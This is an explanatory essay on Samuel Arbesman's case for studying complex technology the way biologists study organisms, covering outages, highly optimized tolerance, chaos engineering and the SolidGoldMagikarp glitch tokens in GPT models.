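# Samuel Arbesman's case for studying complex technology as biologists study living things

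## Why Arbesman compares technology to living things

Samuel Arbesman is a complexity scientist with a doctorate in computational biology. He is a venture partner at the investment firm Lux Capital and an adjunct professor at Case Western Reserve University. In his book *Overcomplicated: Technology at the Limits of Comprehension* (2016), he argues that much modern technology has become too complex for anyone to understand fully, and that people should study it roughly as biologists study organisms.

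In *Tech's Not Our God. Or Our Devil*, an excerpt from the opening of his book, Arbesman (2016) argues that in many cases even the people who build and maintain websites, trading systems, city infrastructure, scientific models and supply chains no longer fully understand them. He starts with 8 July 2015, when a computer problem grounded United Airlines' planes, the New York Stock Exchange halted trading, and The Wall Street Journal's website went down. People on Twitter suspected a cyberattack by China or the hacker group Anonymous. Arbesman thought the more likely cause was buggy software that nobody fully understood.

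This is fairly weak evidence. An outage shows that somebody failed to foresee a fault, but it doesn't show that nobody could have understood the system. Arbesman has a better example in the Toyota cars that accelerated without the driver's command, which he discussed on the podcast Point of Inquiry (*Comprehending the Incomprehensible*, 2016). People suspected sticky pedals and then floor mats, but neither explained every crash. By his account, those who examined the software could conclude only that code so tangled would more likely than not cause failures of this kind, and no one could identify the line responsible. He also said that standard programming practices would have cut the risk significantly, so some of the trouble came from poor workmanship rather than a limit of the human mind.

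The podcast's host, Josh Zepps, asked what was new about this, since an old thought experiment holds that no single person knows how to make a pencil. Arbesman agreed that division of labour long ago put whole products beyond any one person's knowledge. He said the change in the past couple of decades is that experts often cannot work out why something went wrong. He attributes this to computers, borrowing the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's phrase "radical novelty": an airplane may have millions of components, but a program may have tens of millions of lines, all interconnected. Still, the change looks like one of degree, because his own book describes a similar case from 1977, when a scientist at a particle accelerator in Strasbourg told the visiting scholar Thomas Homer-Dixon that "no one understands this machine completely."

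### How systems become too complicated

Arbesman attributes the complexity of technology to three forces, each reasonable on its own. Builders add new parts to old ones (accretion), connect systems to one another, and provide for edge cases, the rare situations that a system must handle but its general rules do not cover.

Accretion leaves old components underneath newer ones, often after the people who understood them have retired or died. In an essay for Nautilus, *Why Our Genome and Technology Are Both Riddled With "Crawling Horrors"*, Arbesman describes the US tax agency's website as a modern front for millions of lines of code that programmers wrote by hand in the early 1960s. Replacing such a system is expensive up front and may fail, so engineers make small changes around its edges instead. The result is a kluge, a messy, improvised solution that works, often built on top of older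 ones.

Zepps said an aviation specialist had told him that some of United's reservations still went through the system of Continental, which had merged into United years before. Arbesman compared such layers of old and new systems to an archaeological site. He doubted that a clean replacement would stay clean for long, since the company might merge again and the new system would have to handle that too.

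Interconnection causes a different problem. When one program passes information to another, both become more useful, but the receiving program may respond in ways that nobody expected. Engineers try to limit this by dividing a system into modules and by abstraction, which means hiding a component's details so that other people can use it without knowing them. In *Samuel Arbesman on The Magic of Code*, a 2025 interview on The Jim Rutt Show, Arbesman called it an extraordinary achievement that programmers can mostly ignore the levels beneath the one they work on. But in a Reddit question-and-answer session, *Science AMA Series* (2016), he explained that modules often turn out to interact after all, and an engineer then needs to know about some part of the system far from her own. Putting a specialist in charge of each part is therefore not enough to understand the whole system.

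Arbesman uses a calendar program as his example of edge cases. Besides the usual 365 days, the program has to handle leap years, time zones and further complications. Without these rules it would be easy to understand, but its dates would be wrong from the first 29 February. Arbesman therefore expects good engineering practice to slow the growth of complexity but not stop it, because much of the complexity comes from the world the program has to deal with.

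### Physics thinking and biological thinking

In the Ars Technica extract from *Overcomplicated* (2016), Arbesman distinguishes two ways of studying a system. Physics thinking means looking for a few unifying laws by abstracting details away, as James Clerk Maxwell did when he explained electricity and magnetism with a handful of equations. Biological thinking means attending to detail, diversity and history, and accepting modest, partial models. Both aim at general theories that make predictions, but they differ in how much detail they discard. Arbesman worries that in biology the discarded details often include the edge cases, which may be what most needs explaining. He knows the division is rough, since the biologist Charles Darwin was a great unifier.

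Arbesman considers technology closer to biology than to physics, partly because of how its parts differ and interact. A physicist can often treat a gas as a collection of identical particles. But a cell contains a huge variety of proteins, and a biologist studying how blue whales mate may have to consider everything from their DNA to the temperature of the sea. The parts of an organism are also hard to understand separately. A biologist can examine the nucleus of an amoeba alone, but needs the rest of the cell to see what the nucleus does. Large technological systems are more like organisms than gases because they have many interacting modules.

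Living things also have a history, and evolution modifies what is already there. Humans get back pain because their skeletons first evolved for walking on four legs. The honeylocust tree grows huge thorns that, on one theory, protected its leaves from long-extinct mammoths and giant ground sloths. Very different organisms still share ancient stretches of DNA, which Arbesman calls "the legacy code of biology".

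Arbesman warns in the Nautilus essay against pushing the comparison too far. People who confuse natural selection with engineering design see purposes in evolution that are not there. Evolution also works over long periods and with enormous waste, so it can deal with obsolete parts in ways that a tax agency cannot.

### Robust and fragile at once

Organisms and machines also both withstand a great deal but can fail because of something small. Humans live in almost every climate, yet a tiny change in one person's genome can cause dwarfism, and two copies of that mutation cause death. Gmail was once partly down for 18 minutes because a slight error in a routine update made many working servers appear unavailable.

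Arbesman connects these cases with highly optimized tolerance. Systems with this property are tuned to withstand expected disturbances, which makes them fragile to rare or unforeseen ones. The physicist Jean Carlson and the engineer John Doyle introduced the idea in papers published in 1999 and 2000. In one of them, *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, they model a forest as a grid in which a spark burns every tree connected to the spot where it lands. The planter knows where sparks are likely to land and wants to keep as much timber as possible. The best layouts are dense, with many firebreaks where sparks are common and few where they are rare. Such a forest does very well on average. But a single tree growing in a firebreak lets the fire through, and if sparks begin to land evenly across the grid, large fires become more frequent than small ones.

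An invented example with two disturbances shows the arithmetic. One has probability 0.9 and the other 0.1. The designer has one unit of protection to share between them, and the loss from each disturbance is 1 divided by its share. If the common disturbance gets share *s*, the expected loss is

0.9/*s* + 0.1/(1 − *s*).

An equal split gives an expected loss of 1.8 + 0.2 = 2. The loss is smallest where its derivative is zero, which means 0.9/*s*² = 0.1/(1 − *s*)². The common disturbance should therefore get three times the protection of the rare one, 0.75 against 0.25, which lowers the expected loss to 1.2 + 0.4 = 1.6. It gets only three times the protection, although it is nine times as likely, because each extra bit of protection helps less than the last. *Some results on a class of functional optimization problems* (2018) gives Carlson and Doyle's general rule that if loss varies as the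 share to the power −γ, the best share is proportional to the probability to the power 1/(γ + 1). Here γ is 1, so the shares are proportional to the square roots of the probabilities.

| Split (common / rare) | Loss if the common one strikes | Loss if the rare one strikes | Expected loss | Expected loss if the probabilities swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 / 0.50 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.75 / 0.25 | 1.33 | 4 | 1.6 | 3.73 |
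| 0.67 / 0.33 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.65 | 2.85 |

The best split doubles the loss from the rare disturbance, from 2 to 4. It is also the worst of the three if the designer has swapped the probabilities by mistake. A third disturbance that nobody had thought of would get no protection, and under this formula the loss from it would have no upper limit.

The last row of the table shows that a designer who accepts an expected loss about 3% above the minimum can reduce the rare loss from 4 to 3. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002) found the same trade-off in the forest model in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*. On a 128 by 128 grid, weighting large losses more heavily lowered the average yield from 0.904 to 0.900, or to 0.888 with stronger risk aversion, but made disastrous fires far less likely. This kind of fragility therefore depends partly on how much average performance the designer chooses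 to give up.

It is less clear how well the theory describes real systems. In *Power Laws, Highly Optimized Tolerance, and Generalized Source Coding* (2000), Doyle and Carlson reported excellent agreement between a more general version of the model and data on forest fires and web traffic. Newman and colleagues found that the grid forest matched real fires poorly. The share of fires above a given size fell as that size to the power −3/2 in the grid, but to the power −1/2 in records of real fires. Carlson and Doyle themselves wrote that the grid was "emphatically not meant to realistically represent any specific system".

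Arbesman's examples show sensitivity to small changes but don't establish whether optimization caused it. The idea that it did is in some tension with the kluge, which works just well enough and isn't highly optimized. They could both be true if years of patching have tuned a messy system to the problems it has already had. That seems plausible for a tax agency's software, but it would need evidence.

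### Neural networks and partial understanding

When a Reddit user asked in 2016 for a technology too complex to understand, Arbesman named machine learning first, ahead of cars. These systems, he wrote, have "too many interacting variables and parameters" for people to hold in their heads. Engineers know the output and the general shape of the algorithm but may never know in full detail how the system produced it.

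The best-known systems of this kind are neural networks, programs whose behaviour is set by numbers adjusted in training rather than by rules written by hand. The tax agency's code became obscure over decades, but some programmer once understood each piece of it, whereas there may never have been a programmer who understood each piece of a neural network. Arbesman made a similar point in the same session, saying there is little reason for technologies that people evolve or train, rather than design, to match how humans think.

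Arbesman still thinks people can come to understand complex systems better. When another user asked how anyone improves a system that its makers do not understand, he answered that understanding "is not really a binary situation" and that engineers understand part of the system, change something, run into a bug and learn from that. He made much the same point nine years later, in October 2025, on Clearer Thinking's *Do facts have an expiration date?* He said it was becoming clearer, especially with AI, that people do not fully understand the systems they build, but that there is "a whole lot in between complete understanding and complete ignorance", which is where he thinks humanity has been for most of its history.

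This makes the premise easier to defend but less striking, because hardly anyone would claim that one person understands every detail of a large program. The more useful question is which parts people need to understand, and for what purpose.

### Objections from biology and engineering

Tim Newman, who trained as a theoretical physicist (and is not the Newman of the forest study), is dissatisfied with biology's methods, which matters if biologists are to be the model for studying technology. In *Biology is simple* (2015), he argues that biology has collected vast amounts of molecular detail but still struggles to find general principles of the cell. He fears that in a century it will be "a telephone directory of interactions".

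Newman's remedy is to look for simplicity at higher scales. Physicists understand how water flows and freezes through theories that don't refer to molecules, and Carnot, Kelvin and Joule worked out the laws of heat without referring to them either. Newman doubts that large amounts of data on molecular collisions would have helped them find the concept of entropy. Some theories in biology also ignore detail and still predict a good deal, such as Motoo Kimura's theory of genetic drift, which treats much evolutionary change as random. Newman does not want physicists to apply equations to everything in biology, and he says writing down the quantum equation for a whole cell would be useless. He wants simplicity but not elegance, which he considers a poor guide in biology.

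Newman was writing about cells, and his example of water doesn't fit software well because water molecules are all alike. His example of a city fits better. A city, like a program, has many different kinds of parts, yet someone trying to understand it learns more from concepts like transport, crime and education than from the inner workings of a cash machine.

Arbesman can accept most of this. In Clearer Thinking, he agrees that every model is a simplification and that its value depends on how much it helps people understand its subject, though a model can simplify so much that it becomes useless or even dangerous. In passages from his book that appear in Farnam Street's *The Need for Biological Thinking to Solve Complex Problems*, he describes the two kinds of thinking as "often complementary" and advises investigators to choose a level of detail, such as the signals in a circuit or the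 overall shape of a program. He and Newman still disagree about where to start. Newman thinks data can test ideas but will not supply them, while Arbesman wants a good deal of prodding and testing before anyone proposes a theory.

Highly optimized tolerance gives some support to both biological and physics thinking. Carlson and Doyle warn that it is hard to predict which details will matter in such systems, which favours Arbesman. But they also suggest that a coarse description, with a careful account of the disturbances and boundary conditions, may be more accurate than a detailed model of the internal interactions. Their theory gives Arbesman one of his better reasons for thinking like a biologist, but it is also physics thinking, because it explains forests, power grids and genomes with one small optimization problem.

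The other doubt is whether engineering resembles evolution at all. The biologist François Jacob argued in 1977 that it does not, because an engineer follows a plan, uses materials prepared for the job and produces something close to perfect, whereas evolution tinkers with whatever is at hand. In *Engineering and Biology*, Calcott, Levy and colleagues (2015) reply that this is a caricature of engineering, and that software is the best counterexample. Many large software projects in the 1970s and 1980s did follow a fixed sequence from requirements to design to programming to testing. By some estimates more than half of large projects failed, and critics often blamed the rigid sequence. Most programmers have since moved to repeated small releases, each building on the last, with goals that change along the way. Calcott and colleagues quote the computer scientists Brian Foote and Joseph Yoder,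 who called the standard architecture of software a "Big Ball of Mud" and said people build such systems "because they work". In *Biological Realms in Computer Science*, the programmer Didier Verna draws on his own experience to reach a similar view.

This supports what Arbesman says about tinkering and history well, with two limits. First, Calcott and colleagues defend biologists who borrow from engineering, while Arbesman borrows in the opposite direction. The fact that software and organisms both grow by tinkering does not establish that a field biologist's methods will work on software. Second, Calcott and colleagues say that biology and engineering are not identical, since engineers have goals, at least in the short term. Because they also say there is no general answer to whether biology is like engineering, each comparison needs checking separately.

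They propose checking a metaphor by turning it into a model precise enough for different people to agree on what it means. Highly optimized tolerance meets that standard, but "legacy code" as a name for old DNA so far does not.

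## Studying glitches, cataloguing behaviour and valuing generalists

Arbesman draws practical advice from comparing technology with organisms. He wants people to learn from glitches, the unexpected failures or behaviours that show where a system works differently from how they thought it did. He also wants them to catalogue what systems do, as naturalists catalogue plants and animals. He values generalists, people who know enough about several fields to see how the parts of a system interact.

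### Learning from glitches

Learning from a glitch takes four steps: noticing that a system has done something unexpected, asking which belief about the system this contradicts, revising that belief, and repeating the process with the next surprise. Arbesman gave a short version of this in his Reddit session. On Point of Inquiry, he went further, saying that watching things go wrong is increasingly the only way to gain insight into very complex technologies.

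Arbesman's *In Praise of Glitches* gives the example of Fastly, a company that stores copies of web pages and delivers them quickly for sites such as CNN, Reddit and The New York Times. When Fastly went down in June 2021, many large websites went down with it. People who had never heard of the company learned that these sites, which they may have thought ran independently, shared a supplier, and they could then ask what else the sites shared.

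But the same reasoning can mislead. People looked for a connection between the three outages of July 2015, but as far as Arbesman could tell, the systems had separate faults. He told Point of Inquiry that The Wall Street Journal's website might have gone down because the stock exchange had, but that nobody was sure. Simultaneous failures can have a common cause or be mostly coincidence, so a belief revised after a failure needs checking against other evidence, a step Arbesman's short version leaves out.

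People also learn more from a glitch when they have a precise idea of what should have happened. A practitioner commenting on Arbesman's *Harvard Business Review* essay, *Why Technologists Should Think Like Biologists*, reported learning about digital financial reports by looking for basic accounting relations that did not hold as expected. Accountants know exactly how such relations should come out, so a mismatch is easy to spot. Most users of a phone or a website have only a vague idea of what should happen inside it, so they learn much less from a failure.

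Sometimes a glitch is valuable for what it produces. In the late 1980s the mathematician and writer Clifford Pickover was drawing Julia sets, intricate shapes that a computer makes by repeatedly applying a simple formula to each point. Arbesman explains in *Happy Accidents* that Pickover programmed them incorrectly and got a wide variety of shapes that looked like single-celled organisms. He noticed the mistake and made use of it. Arbesman concludes that quite simple mathematics can generate lifelike forms, and that accidents are a good way to explore a large space of possibilities. He adds that the shapes only look like protozoa. Pickover learned something about his formula, but nothing about how real cells get their shape.

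### Causing failures on purpose

Biologists sometimes cause mutations deliberately instead of waiting for accidents. Farnam Street gives the example of mutagenesis, in which they irradiate bacteria or expose them to toxic chemicals, hoping that one of the variants will make a chemical they want. Arbesman wrote a program on the same principle, also called Happy Accidents. It randomly changes existing code in Processing, a language for making images, to see what comes out.

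Either technique can produce something useful without anyone learning why it works. A microbiologist who finds a productive strain can grow it without knowing which mutation was responsible. Arbesman says he also wanted to see how the images worked, but to do that he would have to compare the altered code with the original and find which change made the difference.

Netflix breaks its own systems for a more practical reason. Its Chaos Monkey tool deliberately shuts down systems so that engineers are prepared for a real failure, according to Skyline Knowledge Center's *Why Technologists should think like Biologists*, a summary of Arbesman's essay. Engineers call the general approach chaos engineering. Lux Capital's *Why engineers are using chaos to make computers more resilient*, a 2024 podcast episode with Arbesman and the former Netflix engineer Kolton Andrus, describes it as repeatedly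 and randomly challenging a system to test its resilience. Arbesman and Andrus discussed why engineers should plan for resilience from the start of a product's design.

A planned failure is a better experiment than an accidental one, because engineers can write down beforehand what they expect to happen and can stop the test if they are wrong. But random tests often miss rare faults. Suppose one in 1,000 random shutdowns would expose a certain fault. A team that runs 100 shutdowns has about a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of missing it, and would need to run about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding it.

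Engineers can also test only the kinds of failure they have thought of. Switching off a few servers at a time shows them how the system copes with losing servers, but not what happens when a faulty file reaches every machine at once. Chaos engineering can therefore leave a system with the weakness that highly optimized tolerance predicts, because it prepares the system mainly for disturbances that somebody expected.

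### Tracing a failure to its cause

Arbesman enjoys some glitches but says dire failures should be rooted out. In an Aeon essay quoted in SelfAwarePatterns' *Is our tech making the world too complex* (2014), he calls a bug in a video game intriguing but says a surprise from "the very infrastructure of our society" should give people pause.

The runaway Toyota cars are the hardest case for Arbesman's method because, by his account, investigators could blame the software's complexity but not a particular line of code. Zepps contrasted this with the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, after which the physicist Richard Feynman dipped a piece of the shuttle's sealing ring in cold water to show that cold made it vulnerable.

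*The Rise of the Kluges*, Alexander's (2016) review of *Overcomplicated* for The Wall Street Journal, describes a somewhat firmer finding: outside experts who examined the software for a lawsuit concluded that unpredictable interactions between pieces of it had caused at least some of the deaths. American civil courts generally ask whether a claim is "more likely than not" to be true, the phrase Arbesman used for the experts' conclusion, so the experts may have had little reason to go further. It is unclear whether a longer investigation would have found the line.

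Hughey (2016), in *Arbesman insightful, cautionary*, quotes Arbesman's book on the suggestion that drivers shift into neutral if their car accelerated out of control. Arbesman thought this would sound to them like "a callous Band-Aid". It was still useful advice, and drivers could follow it without knowing which line of code was at fault.

Engineers got much further in explaining the outage of 19 July 2024, when an update from the security company CrowdStrike made Windows computers crash every time they started. Schneier on Security's *The CrowdStrike Outage and Market-Driven Brittleness* reports that it affected more than 8.5 million computers and led airlines to cancel nearly 7,000 flights. An article for USENIX, a computing association, traces the crash to an invalid configuration file, and CrowdStrike published its own description within days of the outage.

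Arbesman responded with an essay in The Atlantic, *What the Microsoft Outage Reveals*. Its main claim, stated in its subtitle, is that people discover how fragile their technological infrastructure is only when it is too late. He discussed the interconnected factors behind the failure in an episode based on the essay for his Lux Capital podcast, *The Orthogonal Bet*.

The quick diagnosis doesn't refute Arbesman. Engineers could find the faulty file in days, but few people seem to have expected that one file could ground so many flights. Still, the outage is weak evidence that such systems are beyond understanding, and the remedies were fairly ordinary. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The biggest-ever global outage* recommends sending updates to a small share of machines first and treating configuration files like code. The outage showed that configuration files aren't necessarily safer than programs.

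Releasing updates in stages also lets engineers learn from glitches with less damage. If a faulty file reaches a few hundred computers, they can find the problem and stop the release. In July 2024, a faulty file reached millions of computers, and people had to repair every affected machine by hand.

### Cataloguing a small part of the whole

Field biologists cannot fully describe the systems they study. In the Ars Technica extract, Arbesman explains that they collect and record what they find, and study perhaps how a handful of species interact instead of a region's whole web of life. They stay aware of their assumptions and of how much they leave out. He recommends the same approach for studying a piece of software, a country's laws or the whole internet. In passages that Farnam Street quotes, he also wants these "field biologists" of technology to record failures and bugs.

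A biologist who studies only part of an ecosystem can miss most of its interactions. An imaginary ecosystem of 100 species has 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs of species that might interact. If she studies five species, she sees ten pairs, or about 0.2% of them, and she misses many interactions that involve three or more species. Her work is sound if she says which five she chose and doesn't generalise carelessly to the rest. It goes wrong if one of the five depends on a species she left out, because her notes may contain no sign of this.

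In *The Linnaean Instinct and List-Making*, Arbesman calls the urge to organise one's surroundings the "Linnaean instinct", after Carl Linnaeus, the eighteenth-century Swedish naturalist who classified living things. He considers gathering and organising facts "the precondition for any larger theory". He likes catalogues because they impose some order but leave room for things that fit nowhere. Catalogues also preserve history. People who collect old hardware and software can avoid reinventing it and see where an early choice still constrains later designers.

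Arbesman publishes catalogues of his own. The Overedge Catalog lists new types of research institution, and Microcosm Industries lists simulation toys in the spirit of the city-building game SimCity. He also keeps a list of his lists. He describes the lists as a first step in developing new fields, and they may well be. But they collect examples of a kind of thing, whereas the field biologist in his analogy records how one complicated system behaves, so they provide little evidence about whether cataloguing helps anyone understand such a system.

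The change log of the computer game Dwarf Fortress, which Arbesman quotes in *In Praise of Glitches*, is closer to what he recommends. Its entries include "Giraffe is trainable for war" and honeycombs encrusted with jewels. A reader can guess that the game lets many kinds of object and creature combine under general rules, and that the rules sometimes allow combinations they shouldn't. Confirming the guess would require knowing what caused each error, which a bare list of errors doesn't include.

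### When a catalogue explains something

The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's *Cataloging Life* notes that most species catalogues add some information to each name, but many only list names. Specialists can look things up in these lists, but the lists explain nothing about the animals.

As Winsor explains in *Linnaeus builds a search engine*, botanists and zoologists of Linnaeus's time faced a rapidly growing number of known species, and his system let them find out whether a specimen belonged to one of these and where to read more about it. This made it better than an ordinary index, which requires the reader to know the name already. To make room for new discoveries, Linnaeus put his notes on separate sheets that he could rearrange, and late in life he used something like index cards.

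Even so, his catalogue helped people identify species but didn't explain why they fall into groups. Darwin explained that about a century later, by proposing that similar species descend from common ancestors. This fits Arbesman's view that cataloguing comes before theory, but it also shows that the theory may take a long time and need someone who thinks very differently.

Alexander uses Linnaeus to criticise Arbesman's picture of biologists. Linnaeus was an accomplished collector, but he was also a great system-builder who tried to fit all living things into a single scheme. Alexander concludes that successful science needs both collecting and systematising. Arbesman could agree, since he places his Linnaean instinct halfway between knowing many things and knowing one big thing.

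Engineers have tried to generalize from lists of failures. Surfing Complexity's *Life comes at you fast* applies nine patterns collected by the researcher David Woods to recent outages at GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The patterns are congestion, cascades, conflicts, saturation, lag, friction, tempos, surprises and tangles.

Saturation, which means that a system has reached one of its limits, is a useful category. In *Brief thoughts on the recent Cloudflare outage*, the same blog describes how a program at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, could read a certain file only up to a fixed size. When the file doubled in size, it exceeded that limit and the program failed. An engineer who classifies this failure as saturation has a reason to look for other limits and test what happens when the system reaches them.

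"Surprises" seems less useful, because the word describes how people react to a failure and by itself doesn't help engineers predict the next one. Nine patterns this broad may also fit almost any outage after the fact. A fair test would be to give one group of engineers the patterns and another only the raw reports, then see which group better predicts where a new system will fail.

### The case for generalists

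Arbesman argues for generalists because the boundaries between modules leak, so having a specialist for each part is not enough. In an interview for RealClearBooks' *Technology is Too Complicated*, he quotes the computer scientist Danny Hillis, who says that "each expert knows a piece of the puzzle" but nobody can comprehend the whole.

The Cloudflare failure fits this description. To predict it, someone had to know both that the program had a limit and that the file might double in size. Those facts concern different parts of the system, and a specialist in either part could have done her job well without knowing about the other part.

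In *Overcomplicated*, Arbesman therefore wants people who can see across such boundaries, but he doesn't ask them to master every field. He titled an essay for Wired *Let's Bring The Polymath—and the Dabblers—Back*. When a doctoral student on Reddit asked for career advice, Arbesman recommended broad experience and mentioned his own research on subjects from cities to the pace of scientific discovery.

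But generalists have limited time too. A system with ten components has 45 pairs that might interact, and a generalist who knows four components well can watch only six of those pairs. Arbesman himself says that nobody can really understand all the different domains. Generalists would be most useful where people already know roughly which components affect each other unexpectedly, which they could learn from a good record of past glitches.

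There is little evidence for the value of generalists. In his interviews, Arbesman supports the idea by reasoning about how systems are built, and he doesn't compare teams that have generalists with teams that lack them. Famous polymaths are weak evidence too. According to a post for ICFP, a programming conference, the computer scientist Chris Martens remarked that many supposed polymaths were not polymaths in their own time. Their work happened to open up several fields, and people later saw them as masters of all of them. "Nowadays people that are called polymaths are dabblers," the chemist and novelist Carl Djerassi says in *The Last Days of the Polymath*.

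Arbesman's argument depends on generalists noticing problems that specialists miss, and a few impressive generalists are not enough to show that they do. A better test would measure how long different teams take to diagnose faults that involve more than one part of a system, and how many false alarms they raise. It could also compare generalists with simpler remedies. At Cloudflare, an automatic check on the size of the file might have worked as well as a person who understood both parts.

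### Accepting complexity or managing it

Some engineers found this familiar. The engineer who reviewed *Overcomplicated* in IEEE Spectrum's *Cozying Up to Complexity* (2017) expected the book to recommend simpler systems and was prepared to disagree. Instead, the reviewer found Arbesman saying that systems are unknowably complex and will become more so, and that we should "just get over it". In the longer text that BINUS University reposted, the reviewer complains that Arbesman passes quickly over the ways engineers already manage complexity, such as hiding the details of subsystems and keeping code tidy. The IT worker who writes SelfAwarePatterns reacted similarly to the Aeon essay and was surprised that people were only now noticing the problem.

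Arbesman sometimes sounds resigned. He writes in Nautilus that people may need to "embrace the cruft", meaning the messy material that builds up in old systems. On Point of Inquiry, he called managing complexity a continuing battle that he felt people were losing.

But Arbesman also told Point of Inquiry that engineers should build systems from fairly independent modules and avoid "spaghetti code", in which parts of a program refer to one another in a tangle. On Reddit, he called abstraction one of the most important ideas in engineering. He also recommended simulations, which let people explore the limits of a system's behaviour without understanding all its details. When a user suggested giving up logical design for programs that evolve or learn, he welcomed the new techniques but pointed out that a solution is easier to debug if engineers understand it.

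The reviewer is wrong if "get over it" means doing nothing. Arbesman argues that people can improve a system they only partly understand, and programmers do this every day when they fix bugs in programs that none of them knows completely. He admits that such improvements may have unexpected consequences, which are tolerable in a game but much less so in a car, where engineers would want to know how a change could fail before they sold it. The complaint about emphasis is fairer, because modular design and staged releases would probably prevent more failures than a love of glitches.

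Alexander thinks Arbesman is "undoubtedly right" that full understanding of these systems is a dream. His deeper objection is that scientists gave up that dream centuries ago and still found general laws. Isaac Newton admitted that he did not know what caused gravity, yet he produced a mathematical theory that covered both falling stones and planets. Humility is therefore no reason to prefer modest, partial models. To justify them, Arbesman needs his separate argument that technology has too many different, interacting parts for a general theory to capture what matters.

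He also thinks some complexity is worth having. He told a Reddit user that a self-driving car that can handle bad weather and erratic pedestrians is safer than a simpler one, even though it is harder to understand. He said the complexity is acceptable as long as engineers add it intentionally and are aware of the unexpected consequences. The second condition is hard to meet, since engineers can prepare for surprises in general but cannot list specific ones in advance.

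## Studying AI models by observing what they do

Three years after *Overcomplicated* appeared, 23 researchers made a similar proposal for algorithms. *Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019) called for a science modelled on ethology, the study of animal behaviour. Iyad Rahwan told Quanta Magazine (2019) that the idea came from his friendship with Iain Couzin, an expert on animal behaviour. Rahwan had wondered why Couzin wasn't studying online bots, and Couzin became a co-author.

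Rahwan and colleagues pointed out that the people who build algorithms mostly measure how well they do a set task, such as playing Go or recognising faces. Few of them have training in sampling or behavioural experiments, and they tend not to ask how an algorithm behaves outside its task. Outsiders often cannot examine the code, because companies keep it secret. *Machine Behavior Needs to Be an Academic Discipline*, an earlier Nautilus essay by some of the same researchers, adds that there are theoretical limits to checking what code will do without running it. That argument is weaker than it sounds, because engineers can still prove things about particular programs even though no method can check every possible one. Running a program also shows only what it does with the inputs somebody tried.

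Rahwan and colleagues took their questions from the ethologist Nikolaas Tinbergen, who shared a Nobel Prize in 1973. Tinbergen asked four things about any behaviour: what mechanism produces it, how the individual animal develops it, what function it serves, and how it evolved. All four can also be asked about machines. A driverless car changes lanes because of its driving rules and what its sensors can detect (mechanism). An image classifier's behaviour depends on the pictures in its training set (development). A trading strategy spreads when it makes money and rival firms copy it (function). Early choices in the design of microprocessors still shape computers (evolution). The researchers admit that machines evolve very differently from animals, because machines have designers with goals and a software update can copy one change to millions of cars at once.

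In *Minds, Machines and Herbert Simon*, the network scientist Petter Holme (2021) raises an objection to studying technology as biologists study living things. Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, thought that artefacts are the way they are because someone fitted them to a purpose and a setting. Holme takes this to mean that people should study artefacts as designed things. He also asks what a biological analogy adds, since calling the bots on social media an "ecosystem" is worthwhile only if some results or methods from ecology carry over. But he isn't sure that Simon's view still holds.

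His doubt seems reasonable for neural networks. Engineers choose a network's structure, training data and training goal, but nobody decides how it should respond to most of what people type into it. Knowing its design therefore helps people understand its purpose more than it helps them predict its failures.

### A glitch traced to its cause

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) reported in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* that certain strings of text made OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 behave very strangely. Language models are neural networks that continue a text.

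A language model works with tokens, which are chunks of text such as a short word or part of a longer one, often including the space in front. Before training, a separate program builds the list of tokens, called the vocabulary. For GPT-2, this program started with the smallest units of text, joined the pair that most often occurred together into a new token, and repeated this thousands of times, so any string common enough in the sample text became a single token. GPT-2 and GPT-3 share a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

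Each token has its own list of numbers, called an embedding, which the model looks up whenever it reads that token. The numbers start out random, and training adjusts them according to the texts in which the token appears. If a token hardly ever appears, the model gets almost no chance to learn how to use it.

The token " SolidGoldMagikarp" is the name of a Reddit user. Readers commenting on *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* traced it and several other strange tokens to r/counting, a forum where people count upwards by posting one number at a time. The most active members had posted tens or even hundreds of thousands of times, so their names appeared often enough in the text used to build the vocabulary to become tokens. One reader suggested that developers later filtered out such comments, so the names hardly appeared in the text used to train the model. The filtering is a guess,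 but mismatches between vocabulary and training text are well established.

When people asked a model to repeat one of these tokens, it often couldn't. According to a Twitter thread from that month, *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023), ChatGPT reliably replied "distribute" when asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", while an older OpenAI model replied "disperse". In other cases, models gave evasive answers or insulted the user.

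At least some of the evasions probably happened because the model responded as if the phrase were blank, not because it was avoiding the phrase. A reader found this explanation after asking ChatGPT what a certain string of Japanese characters meant. It replied that he hadn't given enough information, and when he asked it to repeat his question, it wrote only "What is?" One of the discoverers admitted in the comments that it was tempting to read a psychology into the evasions.

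Another symptom was not unique to these tokens. Rumbelow and Watkins had noticed that many of them produced varying answers at a setting where the model always picks the most likely next token and should therefore give the same answer every time. A commenter replied that ordinary prompts did this too, because rounding made the probabilities differ by about 1% from one run to the next. Without testing ordinary prompts as well, an observer could easily have attributed the variation to the tokens.

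Tinbergen's questions about mechanism, development, evolution and function work quite well for these odd tokens. The mechanism is an embedding that the network never learned to use, and it developed because the token was nearly absent from training. The evolutionary explanation is that GPT-3 inherited GPT-2's vocabulary, including Reddit names, much as the tax agency's website inherited code from the 1960s. The odd tokens themselves seem to have no function, although giving common strings their own tokens lets a model process text in fewer steps.

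But the explanation also depends on how engineers designed the system. They build the vocabulary and train the model in separate steps, on different text, which someone who knew only the strange replies would have struggled to guess. This case therefore fits well with Holme's suggestion that a study of design could complement the biological approach. Rumbelow and Watkins also found the glitch partly by looking inside the model, as well as by watching its replies. In a follow-up post, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), they explain that they had been grouping similar embeddings and noticed the odd tokens because they lay close to the centre of the whole set.

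OpenAI appears to have fixed the problem in ChatGPT by 14 February 2023, but people kept looking for such tokens. One reader wrote a script that sent tokens one by one to a version of GPT-3 and recorded every token it failed to repeat, including "herical", which was not in the original group. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) automated the search across many models, so that developers could look for these tokens routinely. They used the models' internal numbers to pick out suspicious tokens and prompts to confirm them. They typically found that between 0.1% and 1% of a vocabulary was badly under-trained, or about 50 to 500 tokens in a vocabulary the size of GPT-2's.

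### Easy questions that models get wrong

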